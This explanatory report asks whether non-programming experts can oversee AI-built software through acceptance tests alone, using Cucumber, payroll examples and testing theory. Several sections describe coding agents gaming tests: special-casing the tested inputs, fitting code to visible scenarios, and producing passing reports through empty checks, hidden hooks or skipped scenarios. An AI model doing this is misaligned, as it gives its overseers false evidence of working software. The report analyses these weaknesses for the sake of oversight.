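# Can domain experts who do not program oversee AI-built software through acceptance tests alone?

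## How acceptance tests work and what overseeing software through them would require

An acceptance test is an executable check, stated in terms of the user's work, that a customer uses to decide whether to accept a piece of software. Programmers also write tests for themselves, but those mostly examine small internal parts of a program and make sense only to someone who can read the code. An acceptance test for a payroll system checks, for example, that a payslip shows the expected pay for a given number of hours at a given rate. For more than twenty years, programmers have looked for ways to write these tests so that a computer can run them and the customer can read them.

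Acceptance tests were meant to be readable by domain experts, people who know the work the software is for but do not write or read code, such as nurse managers or accountants. Until recently, these experts needed programmers to build the software. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code with little human help, can now build it instead. One proposal is that the expert can oversee the agent's work through acceptance tests alone. The expert describes the wanted behaviour in examples, the agent works until every example passes, and the expert accepts the result. The appeal is that someone who can tell a right payslip from a wrong one could have payroll software without hiring anybody who can read its code. This is also a question of overseeing AI, because the agent may write both the program and the code that tests it, and the expert then judges an AI system's work on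 evidence that the same system produced.

### From Fit tables to Gherkin

The idea that customers could own tests came from Extreme Programming, a method of building software in short cycles with a customer close at hand. *FIT for testing* (2002), an early notice of Ward Cunningham's tool Fit, says Cunningham was addressing one of the method's harder demands, that customers should specify automated acceptance tests and ideally write them. *Fit* (2005), which announced version 1.1, describes customers giving examples in Word or Excel and programmers turning them into tests.

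A Fit test is a table. *Testing Calculations with ColumnFixture Tables*, a chapter of Rick Mugridge and Cunningham's handbook on the tool, begins with a shop that gives a 5 percent discount on purchases of more than $1,000. The left column of the table holds amounts, the next holds the discount that the customer expects, and Fit colours each expected value after comparing it with what the program returned. Four of the eight rows came out like this:

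| Amount | Expected discount | Fit's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 999.00 | 0.00 | green |
| 1000.00 | 0.00 | red (the program returned 50.00) |
| 1010.00 | 50.50 | green |
| 1100.00 | 55.00 | green |

The program gave the discount at exactly $1,000, where the rule withholds it, and a shopkeeper can see the mistake without opening the program. A second table in the chapter has a failure that is harder to interpret. Its rule allows credit to customers of more than 12 months' standing, and one row expects credit for a customer of exactly 12 months. The program refuses and the row turns red, but the chapter points out that the test or the written rule could be wrong. A red row shows only that the table and the program disagree, so someone still has to work out which of them to change.

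FitNesse's *Fit Specification* gives the documents to "the customers and domain experts" and lets them lay out a table however they like. Fit therefore cannot interpret a table without a fixture, a piece of code that the team's programmers write to check that type of table against the program. Every later tool in this family has kept the split between a readable part that belongs to the expert and a connecting part that belongs to programmers.

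Dan North taught programmers test-driven development, in which they write a small test first and then just enough code to pass it. North found that much of their confusion went away when the discussion was about behaviour instead of tests. This led to behaviour-driven development (BDD), a way of building software from examples of behaviour agreed between business and technical people. In 2004 North and the business analyst Chris Matts extended BDD to requirements and settled on a template for each example: Given some situation, When an event occurs, Then expect some result.

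North also wrote an early program for running such examples, but according to the first notes on Cucumber, its users had to write them in the programming language Ruby. A later version accepted ordinary sentences, and Aslak Hellesøy created Cucumber from it in 2008. In InfoQ's *BDD Tool Cucumber is 10 Years Old* (2018), Hellesøy says he named the Given-When-Then language Gherkin to distinguish it from the tool. By 2017, people were downloading Cucumber 20 million times a year.

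### One scenario, from sentence to result

Gherkin calls each example a scenario, and a scenario is one acceptance test. Here is one about a nurse's weekly pay:

```
Scenario: A week with one long day
  Given a nurse paid 30 dollars an hour
  When she works four 8-hour days and one 12-hour day
  Then her gross pay is 1380 dollars
```

A nurse manager can check the pay calculation on paper. Four 8-hour days and one 12-hour day make 44 hours. The first 40 hours at 30 dollars each come to 1,200 dollars. The remaining 4 are paid at time and a half, or 45 dollars each, which adds 180 dollars for a total of 1,380 dollars.

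To a computer these sentences have no meaning yet. Cucumber takes them one at a time and searches for a step definition, the code that connects a sentence of a scenario to the software and performs the check. In the programming language JavaScript the three step definitions could look like this:

```
Given('a nurse paid {int} dollars an hour', function (rate) {
  this.rate = rate
})
When('she works four {int}-hour days and one {int}-hour day',
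  function (shortDay, longDay) {
    this.pay = grossPay(this.rate,
      [shortDay, shortDay, shortDay, shortDay, longDay])
})
Then('her gross pay is {int} dollars', function (expected) {
  assert.equal(this.pay, expected)
})
```

The words in quotation marks are a pattern, in which {int} stands for a whole number. When the pattern matches a sentence, Cucumber passes the number in that position to the code. The first step definition receives 30 and stores it. The second receives 8 and 12, passes five shifts to the payroll program and stores the answer. The last receives 1380 and compares it with that answer. The scenario has no comma in 1380 because the pattern matches only digits. With a comma, Cucumber would find no match, mark the step yellow for "undefined" and skip any steps after it. Cucumber ignores the keywords Given, When and Then when matching, as they are only for human readers.

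The payroll program is a separate piece of code:

```
function grossPay(rate, shifts) {
  let hours = 0
  for (const shift of shifts) hours += shift
  const overtime = Math.max(0, hours - 40)
  return (hours - overtime) * rate + overtime * rate * 1.5
}
```

The program adds up the hours and pays those beyond 40 at one and a half times the ordinary rate. For this nurse it returns 1380, the comparison succeeds, and Cucumber marks the scenario as passed, in green. If the program had paid all 44 hours at the ordinary rate, it would have returned 1320, the comparison would have raised an error, and the last step would have turned red.

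The nurse manager can read the scenario and the coloured report, but everything between them is code. Patkar, Chiş and colleagues examined 13 BDD tools in *Interactive Behavior-driven Development* and found that all of them present results either as a count of passes and failures or as a report that adds charts and colours to that count. None of the tools showed the invoice itself to the person who had asked for it.

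### What a green result depends on

O'Reilly's *Returning Results*, an extract from *The Cucumber Book*, explains that Cucumber runs the code in a step definition and counts the step as passed if the code raises no error. Cucumber's documentation gives the rule as "Anything besides 'fail' is a pass."

In the nurse's case, suppose the line that begins with "assert" read `this.pay === expected` instead. That line also compares the two numbers, and on a wrong payslip it would yield the value "false". Cucumber ignores that value, so the step would pass for any payslip. It would also pass if somebody deleted the line and left the step definition empty. Fit had the same weakness. An unfinished part of the specification at FitNesse describes a fixture that marks every cell right as long as no error occurs. Most testing tools signal failure through errors in this way. A programmer who read the step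 definition would notice the ineffective check in seconds, but the weakness becomes serious when nobody reads it.

Two other parts of the testing process are hidden from the expert. The first is the hook, a block of code that runs before or after each scenario, usually for chores such as emptying a database. According to Cucumber's reference pages, people who read only the scenarios cannot see what a hook does, so any set-up that matters to them should go in the scenario file. For example, if a hook sets the overtime threshold to 40 hours before each test, the nurse's pay comes out right in the test, but the live payroll, which never runs the hook, may be using 44. The second is the choice of which scenarios to run. Labels on scenarios allow a run to include some and leave out the rest, so a report can show every test passing because the difficult cases were never run. An expert can catch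 this by counting the scenarios, but a hook does not change the count.

A course page from the Milwaukee School of Engineering instructs students to check their tests by breaking the program on purpose, running all the tests again and confirming that at least one fails. A domain expert cannot edit the program, but could change 1380 to 1381 in the scenario and see whether the last step fails. That would expose an empty step definition but not the hook, because the program would still return 1380 under test and the altered step would fail as expected.

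### What "alone" means

The MSOE page also states the proposal in its simplest form: "the client accepts the software once it passes all tests". The people who developed these tools, however, combined the tests with discussion and explanation of the rules. In Cucumber's *The world's most misunderstood collaboration tool*, Hellesøy says that anyone who thinks Cucumber is a testing tool is wrong. The process Hellesøy describes starts with a workshop where a business analyst, a programmer and a tester work out the examples together. The programmer and tester are there mainly to ask questions until they understand. In *A Vision for Fit*, a product manager spends an hour or two at a whiteboard explaining financial rules to the team, answering questions and inventing examples, before anyone uses Fit. The time the team spends on the tool itself is "almost ridiculously small". The Fit handbook chapter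 acknowledges that the tests cannot define all situations, and calls for general statements of the rules and discussion among the people concerned to cover what the examples leave out.

Current advice is similar. *Effective Behavior Driven Development* (Rose, 2026) divides the practice into discovering examples, formulating them as scenarios and automating them. Discovery needs a product owner who has time for the team, and automation needs a delivery team that cares about the quality of its code. The whole team is responsible for that quality.

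The proposal for domain experts and coding agents removes most of these people. "Alone" here means strictly that the pass report is the expert's only evidence about the software. The expert writes or approves the scenarios and sees which of them passed, but does not read code, have a programmer read it for them, or make any other check, such as trying the program by hand, comparing its output with last month's payroll, or asking a second AI system to review the first one's work. Few people would choose to work this way, but the strict definition separates what the tests contribute from what other people and checks contribute.

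Some engineers would object in principle to relying on acceptance tests alone. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) argues that testing alone cannot satisfy the desire for quality, and that trusting a system, especially a safety-critical one, requires some understanding of how it works inside. The paper uses this claim to motivate a method for turning scenarios into explanations, but does not test the claim. The claim also seems too broad, since hospitals have long run payroll on bought software that no one on the wards understands. But someone at the supplier understood that software, or could have, and the hospital relied on them, whereas an expert working alone with an agent has no such person to rely on.

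### Three conditions

The pass report is enough only if three conditions all hold, and any one of them can fail while the other two are met.

**The expert can state and judge the right scenarios.** This means thinking of the cases that matter, giving the correct result for each, and noticing when a scenario that someone else drafted is wrong. Patkar and colleagues include a deliberate error of this kind in a restaurant example. A customer orders one cappuccino at 4 euros with 7 percent tax, and the scenario expects a bill of 7.28 euros instead of 4.28. In a team, people would probably discuss the failing test and someone would correct the scenario. An agent told to make every scenario pass might instead produce a till that charges 7.28. Leaving out a check can do as much damage as getting one wrong. In MSOE's teaching example, a phonebook program, the scenario for adding a person also checks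 that the book then holds exactly one entry, because a program that added extra records would otherwise pass.

**Pass reports must be accurate.** Every scenario must have run, each step definition must check what its sentence states, and the program under test must behave like the one people will use. A mistake can make a report inaccurate, such as a step definition that only returns the result of a comparison, which Cucumber ignores. So can test gaming, in which an agent passes the tests without doing the task.

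**Software that passes also behaves acceptably in cases no scenario covers.** A correct scenario and an honest report do not guarantee this, as the nurse's payslip shows. The program above pays overtime for hours beyond 40 in a week, but another program might pay it for hours beyond 8 in a day. For four 8-hour days and one 12-hour day, both count 4 hours of overtime, return 1,380 dollars and pass. If the nurse instead works three 12-hour days, the weekly rule gives 36 ordinary hours and 1,080 dollars, while the daily rule gives 12 hours of overtime and 1,260 dollars. This difference could plausibly arise in a hospital. US federal law generally requires overtime pay after 40 hours in a week and not after 8 in a day, but CTAS, an advisory service for Tennessee's county governments, notes special provisions on this point for hospitals and similar employers. A scenario with three 12-hour days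 would distinguish the two programs, provided the nurse manager thought to write one. No scenario about the amount of pay would reveal whether every nurse on the ward can open the others' payslips.

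## Theory: what a set of passing tests can establish

A passing scenario establishes that the software gave the expected result in one case, but a nurse manager needs a payroll program to pay every nurse correctly in future weeks. Concluding from the tested cases that the program will handle untested ones takes an argument, and computer scientists have disagreed for more than fifty years about which arguments are good enough.

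### Why nobody can try everything

Dijkstra (1969) made the pessimistic case in *Notes on Structured Programming* with an example from hardware. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would use.

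Someone who tests a circuit as a black box, by entering numbers and checking the results, can only sample its behavior and may never test whole classes of difficult cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence". His argument was about black boxes, although people often quote the line as a verdict on all testing. His remedy was to look inside, and to write programs whose structure lets a reader argue that they are correct. A domain expert working alone with a coding agent cannot use that remedy, so the limit on black-box testing applies in full.

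The more parts a program has, the less likely it also is that the whole program is correct. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole is correct at roughly pᴺ. With 100 parts that are each 99 percent likely to be correct, that chance is about 37 percent.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, which can be proved correct by trying them all. If a hospital has 12 pay grades and 3 kinds of shift, a nurse manager can check all 36 hourly rates against the pay agreement. Checking pay for every possible week is harder. If shifts run from 0 to 12 hours in quarter-hour steps, each day can take 49 values and a week 49⁷, or about 678 billion. A computer that calculated pay for a million weeks a second would finish in eight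 days, but somebody would still have to know the correct pay for each week.

### Who knows the right answer

Testers call the source of the right answer a test oracle. In a scenario, the domain expert is the oracle, who works out the answer of 1,380 dollars on paper and writes it after "Then". Working out the answers for all 678 billion weeks, at one minute each, would take one person more than a million years.

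Oracles, the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, vary widely in how much work they take. Anybody can see that a program has crashed, and a computer can automatically check that no payslip is negative. Checking that a payslip is exactly right takes either a person who knows the rules or a second, trusted program, which an expert commissioning new software often doesn't have. The AI agent could write one, but both programs could then contain the same misreading of the overtime rule and give the same wrong answer.

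Writing acceptance tests can be harder for scientists than for nurse managers. Dijkstra observed that we want computers to do what we could never do ourselves. A scientist who orders a simulation because nobody knows the result can't write the expected result that follows "Then" in a test. The scientist has to use simplified cases with known answers instead, and those may be the cases where the program is least likely to go wrong.

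Some requirements, such as "No nurse can open another nurse's payslip", apply to every case rather than specify one right answer. A scenario can test whether one nurse is refused after following one link to one colleague's payslip. If the payslip opens, the requirement has failed. If it stays shut, the expert has learned only about that nurse, that link and that moment. Many requirements for privacy, security and preventing data loss have this form, and scenarios are much better at showing that such requirements are violated than that they are met.

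### Honest programs with different rules

Two programs can pass the same scenarios and follow different rules without anyone having cheated. The weekly overtime rule (beyond 40 hours) and the daily one (beyond 8) agreed on the nurse's 44-hour week. Here is how they compare over several weeks at the same rates of pay:

| Week | Weekly rule | Daily rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four 8-hour shifts and one 12-hour shift | $1,380 | $1,380 |
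| Five 12-hour shifts | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Three 8-hour shifts | $720 | $720 |
| Three 12-hour shifts | $1,080 | $1,260 |
| Six 8-hour shifts | $1,560 | $1,440 |

The programs match in the five-shift weeks because, when all five shifts are at least 8 hours long, the hours beyond 8 in each day add up to exactly the hours beyond 40 in the week. On a ward where everyone works that way, a nurse manager could write 500 different, correct scenarios and both programs would pass them all. Researchers have built software that looks for cases on which such programs differ and asks a person about them.

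Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give a more extreme pair of programs. Each receives the answers to four yes-or-no questions and then either acts or does nothing. One acts when the answers to questions 1 and 3 match, and the other acts when the answers to questions 2 and 4 match. Of the 16 possible inputs, the programs behave identically on the 8 used as tests and do opposite things on the other 8. A tester could therefore check half of all possible inputs, see every test pass, and still have a program that is wrong on the entire other half. Budd and colleagues add that, for all but trivial kinds of program, no general procedure can decide whether passing a given finite set of tests guarantees correctness.

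Testers usually try to get around this by dividing the possible inputs into classes and taking a test or two from each. A nurse manager would probably do the same without knowing it was an established technique, by testing an ordinary week, a week with overtime and a week with a public holiday. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that this works perfectly only if all the cases in a class succeed or fail together. "A week with overtime" is not such a class, because a program with the daily rule gets a week of four 8-hour shifts and one 12-hour shift right but a week of six 8-hour shifts wrong. The correct division is obvious after the failure, and Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing it then to shooting an arrow and painting the target where it lands.

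Hamlet and Taylor show that dividing the inputs into classes fine enough to be safe would amount to proving the program correct, which would make testing unnecessary. They also report that earlier comparisons had found testing by classes barely better than picking the same number of inputs at random. They still consider the technique essential for finding faults, and the only way to look for rare catastrophic ones. They object to what people infer when the tests pass.

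### How much a clean run is worth

Jeffries, an advocate of Extreme Programming, replies to Dijkstra that inspection and formal proof cannot give complete certainty either, and that all of these techniques can, "at some cost", reduce errors to whatever level the customer wants. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. The question then becomes how low a failure rate n passing tests support.

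Suppose a program gets a fraction p of real payslips wrong. Somebody draws n cases at random from the work it will actually do, and every result is right. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, n tests in a row would all pass less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading: 20 pages without a typo suggest that fewer than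 15 percent of pages have one, and 200 suggest fewer than 1.5 percent. More clean pages would lower the bound further, but not to zero.

| Random tests, all passed | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a hospital pays 400 nurses a week and 20 test payslips come out correct, the program could still get 55 payslips wrong every week. With 300 correct test payslips, that number drops to about 4.

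These are upper bounds, so the true failure rate may be far lower. But a program with several bugs can still pass a short test run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reprint figures from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed bugs from a program one at a time and recorded how often it still failed. After three repairs, the program failed on 0.26 percent of inputs and still had at least three bugs, which the experimenters found later. A program with that failure rate would pass 20 random tests about 95 percent of the time.

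Butler and Finelli, who were concerned with aircraft and nuclear reactors, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years. Jeffries's "whatever level" therefore has a limit, at least for testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as relatively modest.

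Payroll software is an easier case because a tester can run it much faster than it runs in real use. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same one-in-a-billion standard. They add that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. A nurse manager who needs five minutes per payslip would spend 25 hours on 300 of them and 250 hours on 3,000. The expert's time therefore limits the number of tests for this kind of software, and a bound of 1 percent seems about the tightest that most experts would have time to establish.

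### When the bound does not apply

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the software will handle. As long as nothing else changes, a program handles a given week correctly every time or wrongly every time, and the only randomness is in which weeks it is given. Its failure rate therefore depends on where it is used. If the weekly rule is the correct one, a program with the daily rule makes no mistakes on a ward where everyone works five 8-hour shifts, but gets every payslip wrong on a ward where everyone works three 12-hour shifts. Three hundred random payslips from the first ward would give an accurate bound for that ward, but the hospital could not use them to estimate the failure rate on the second.

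Scenarios are rarely a random sample, because people write them to explain a rule or catch a likely mistake. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call the search for mistakes debug testing and contrast it with operational testing, in which testers draw cases in the proportions expected in real use. Only operational testing supports an estimate of reliability. Which method produces the better program depends on the program. Debug testing may find more bugs, but testers can spend their effort on bugs that users would almost never encounter. An expert with time for 20 scenarios should probably still pick awkward weeks, but the formula's 13.9 percent figure for 20 tests would then not apply.

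The bound also fails when the builder knows the tests. The expression (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance that all n tests pass when any of them could have failed. A capable agent that reads the scenarios and revises its code until they pass brings that chance close to 1, whatever p is, so 20 passes are about as likely with a failure rate of 60 percent as with one of 1 percent. The agent need not be dishonest for this to happen. Hamlet and Taylor say of tests that look for particular faults that, once someone has corrected those faults, there is no reason to believe the tests have any further significance. By the time the expert sees the pass report, every scenario that once failed is such a test. Its passing after a repair establishes little because, as Frankl and colleagues explain, an infinite number of different changes would make the same failing tests pass, and those changes can differ in everything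 else they do to the program.

Researchers distinguish visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works, from held-out tests, which it never sees. They often find that coding agents pass a larger share of the visible tests. Only held-out tests can support a bound like 3/n on the failure rate, and only if they are a random sample of real use.

### Special-casing and the odds

At the extreme, an agent can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers only for them. For the nurse's scenario, a single line could return 1380 if the rate is 30 and the shifts are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 12. The program would pass even if it returned 0 for every other combination of rate and shifts.

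Bayes' rule determines how much a test result should shift someone's opinion between two explanations. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the result's chance under one explanation to its chance under the other. A correct general program is certain to pass all the visible scenarios, and so is a program special-cased to them. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds between the two programs stay unchanged whether there are 5 scenarios or 500.

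An example with invented numbers shows what passing tests do accomplish. Suppose the expert initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the program is correct, a 15 percent chance that it is carelessly written and wrong on a tenth of all cases, and a 5 percent chance that it special-cases the test scenarios. Suppose also, in the tests' favor, that the scenarios are random and that nobody revised the carelessly written program to fit them.

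| | Before testing | After 20 passes | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Careless | 15% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Special-cased | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

Carelessness becomes very unlikely, since a program that is wrong on a tenth of cases passes 20 random tests only 12 percent of the time. Special-casing becomes slightly more likely, because carelessness has nearly been ruled out. The odds of correct to special-cased stay at 16 to 1, and another thousand visible scenarios would not change them. But if a special-cased program had a 90 percent chance of failing a held-out scenario, passing that one scenario would raise the odds to 160 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to the two overtime programs, neither of which is special-cased. Their odds do not change however many five-shift weeks they both get right.

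Special-casing 500 varied scenarios is plausibly more work than special-casing 5, and with enough scenarios the general program may become the easier one to write. This is a reason to prefer large, varied suites. But it works by lowering the 5 percent the expert started with, and to justify a lower figure the expert needs evidence about how agents behave, which the passing tests don't provide.

Statisticians call such a starting opinion a prior, and it affects the estimate unusually strongly when no failures have been observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can then lead to conflicting estimates. After 20 clean random tests, one standard neutral prior gives an expected failure rate of 4.5 percent and another gives 2.4 percent. The paper recommends including everything one knows in the prior, since it is "better to be candid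 than conservative". *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) does this for software, with formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about how likely the program is to fail. For software from a coding agent, a candid prior would need information that a pass report does not contain, namely how often such agents misread instructions or tailor code to the tests.

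### The competent programmer hypothesis

Programmers release software after far fewer tests than these bounds require, yet much of it works well enough. The best defence of this practice is the competent programmer hypothesis, which the University of Luxembourg's *Mutation Testing Theory* traces to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It holds that competent programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct, and that their mistakes are small, such as writing 39 instead of 40 or forgetting a case. If so, tests only need to distinguish the correct program from slightly wrong ones, which are far fewer than wrong programs in general.

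The payroll program from the earlier example contains four numbers: a starting total of 0 hours, a minimum of 0 hours of overtime, the threshold of 40 and the multiplier of 1.5. The 44-hour scenario catches a change to any of them except the minimum, which has no effect in a week with overtime. With a threshold of 39, for example, the nurse would get 1,395 dollars. A second scenario, with three 8-hour shifts and an expected 720 dollars, catches a change to the minimum. Together, the two scenarios rule out every version of this program that has one wrong number.

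Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them, rests on this hypothesis. It also relies on what DeMillo and colleagues call the coupling effect, meaning that tests which uncover simple errors are often effective against much more complex ones. According to Budd and colleagues, a pass then proves only that the program is either correct or "pathological". A program is not pathological if a competent programmer wrote it with a good understanding of the task. In Bayesian terms, the hypothesis is a prior that puts nearly all the probability on the correct program and its close neighbours. A few well-chosen tests can then rule out the neighbours.

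The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, is mixed. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, analysed changes to more than 5,000 open-source projects in four programming languages, using a classifier to pick out the bug fixes. A typical fault involved three to four tokens, the words and symbols that make up code. Mutation tools usually change only one token, and their changes seldom matched the real faults. Gopinath and colleagues also call it fairly obviously incorrect that the first version of a large program is close to a right one, but they consider the weaker claim that each single fault is small to be tenable. Their sample is also biased, since bug fixes include only faults that somebody noticed. Ahmed (2021), working from real bugs, likewise found that the hypothesis "seems to be true" but that mutation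 testing lacks important kinds of planted fault.

The code in these studies was written before coding agents were in wide use, so the studies cannot show that the hypothesis holds for agents. An agent may well write code as skilfully as those programmers did, but the hypothesis also requires a good understanding of the task, which is harder to meet. If the nurse manager never mentions which overtime rule applies, an agent could write a flawless program for the daily rule. That program would be right for another hospital rather than a slightly faulty version of the one she needs, and it would pass both scenarios above. A human programmer might ask which rule applies, and the workshops that usually accompany behaviour-driven development give people a chance to ask.

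The argument also depends on the builder's goal. It works for someone who is trying to write a payroll program and uses the tests as a check. If an agent is trying to make the scenarios pass, its faulty programs may be nothing like the correct one, and the same two scenarios rule out far fewer of its mistakes than they did of the slips.

### Tests of the builder

Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, tries to explain why the disasters that computer scientists had predicted mostly did not happen. Hoare reports that software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Yet hardly any of the software had been formally proved correct, and Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence still held.

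Hoare argues that software tests work like product tests in a factory. A manufacturer tests a sample of light bulbs mainly to learn about the production line. If a bulb fails, the manufacturer has to find out what went wrong on the line as well as replace the bulb. In Hoare's view, the real value of software tests is that they detect inadequate methods and skills in the people who produce the code. When a program passes a severe set of tests at the first attempt, it is hard to believe that anything was badly wrong with how they made it. That conclusion also applies to untested cases, because the same people used the same methods on them.

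Hoare compares fixing each error as it appears to swatting the mosquitoes that bite. This quickly removes the errors that show up often but leaves a larger number that rarely do. An agent that keeps patching until every scenario passes is fixing errors this way. Suppose one agent gets 19 of 20 scenarios right on its first run and fixes the last, while another starts with 3 and reaches 20 after forty rounds of patches. The nurse manager receives the same passing report from both, but the first program deserves much more trust in weeks that no scenario covers.

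Reporting the results of the first run would help somewhat, but an agent that had read the scenarios beforehand could have fitted its first version to them. Hoare's precaution against programs adapted to pass their tests was to design many more tests than anyone would have time to run and to choose among them at random at the last minute. Domain experts can do this without reading any code. A nurse manager could draw ten real weeks at random from the ward's records, work out the pay by hand, and keep these tests from the agent until it has finished. If the program passed all ten, the manager could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below 26 percent, however the agent had built it. If one of the ten fails and the agent repairs the program, all ten have become visible tests, and the manager has to draw new ones.

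## Experiments on whether non-programmers can write tests and spot faults

An acceptance test can catch a fault in the daily overtime rule only if somebody thinks of a week with three 12-hour shifts and works out the right pay for it. Researchers have studied whether non-programmers can do these things, mostly before coding agents existed, and have studied each skill separately.

### Writing tests with and without a partner

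Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson ran the experiment closest to the proposal, reported in *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements* (2006). They found that customers could use executable tests to communicate business requirements and check that they were right. But each customer worked "partnered with an IT professional". They also concluded that an average customer may have difficulty learning the technique.

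The partner's presence matters more to the proposal than the pair's success, because the success does not show how much of the work the customer could have done alone. An IT professional sitting next to a customer can suggest a borderline case, notice that two examples contradict each other, or ask what happens when someone cancels an order. A coding agent could take over part of this role, since it can also ask questions and suggest cases, but the tests could then contain the same misreadings as the agent's own program.

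Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* summarises the university's experiments between 1999 and 2003 with spreadsheet users, who worked without a partner on something simpler than acceptance tests. Several experiments were about assertions, which state what a cell may contain, for example that the hours worked in a day must lie between 0 and 24. In a 2001 study, ten people thought aloud while they worked, some with assertions and some without, and the researchers concluded that such users could understand and use them. A statistical comparison in 2002 found that people whose spreadsheets came with assertions were significantly better at fixing bugs. The researchers had written those assertions themselves, so they next studied whether users would add their own. Users did, in a spreadsheet designed to make them curious about the feature.

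An assertion is easier to write than a scenario because the writer doesn't have to work out an exact answer, but it also catches fewer faults. For example, a rule that weekly gross pay must be between $0 and $5,000 would accept every figure that the weekly and daily overtime programs produced for the nurse.

The closest recent experiment on writing tests, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), studied 18 novice programmers. Some used general-purpose AI assistants, and the others used TestCompass, an AI tutor that recommends what to test but leaves the writing to the student. Those with general-purpose AI produced more tests, which generally exercised more of the code, and they rated their tools as more helpful. Those with TestCompass spent longer on their tests and were more likely to run them and inspect the results. If domain experts behaved the same way, having an agent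 draft their scenarios would give them more scenarios, but they would examine them less closely. The comparison is loose, though, because novice programmers write tests in code, about code.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked non-programmers to write acceptance tests for AI-built software and then measured which faults the tests missed. One case report, *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), describes a non-programmer who specified, tested and corrected an app for managing school trips. Another, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026), describes an operator without software training who directed agents in building a healthcare platform. Each report covers one person and has no comparison group. The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could ask thirty nurse managers to write payroll scenarios,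 run the scenarios against a dozen programs with known faults, and count the faults that each manager's scenarios caught.

### What examples do for the builder

There is better evidence that good examples are useful once somebody has written them. In *Talking Tests*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007) gave 15 master's students in computer science six requirements for a library's lending system, with some ambiguities left in on purpose. Each student received three requirements as text only and three as text with a Fit table of inputs and expected results, and answered one question about each. The students worked in two groups, and each group had tables for the three requirements that the other received as text only.

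| Requirement | Correct answers with a Fit table | Correct answers with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 27 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

The tables made a large difference overall, but hardly any on the second and fifth requirements. Students took an average of 8 minutes 23 seconds per question with a table and 7 minutes 48 seconds without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

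The question about the first requirement asked the students for the library member number of Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. The system adds the day, month and year of birth, subtracts the number of letters in the member's name, and subtracts 1 more if somebody already has the result. The right answer was 1991. Ricca and colleagues point to ambiguity over whether the year has two digits or four and whether an apostrophe counts as a letter.

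That answer settles the question about the year, because a two-digit year would give 91, but it leaves the question about the apostrophe open. The date adds up to 2002. If the apostrophe counts, the name has 11 letters and the result is 1991. If it does not, the name has 10 letters and the result is 1992, but an existing member called Filippo Ricca already has that number, so the system subtracts 1 and again gets 1991. A student could misunderstand the apostrophe rule and still answer correctly, much as the daily overtime program paid the nurse correctly for the 44-hour week. Even people who design examples for a living can easily pick one that gives the same result under two readings of a rule.

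The same researchers repeated the work several times. In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues ran two experiments with students in Trento and Turin and again found better understanding without significant extra effort. In *Are Fit tables really talking?*, Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues ran three experiments on using the tables to clarify changes to existing software. Participants' results were more correct with the tables, but the benefit varied substantially with the developers' experience.

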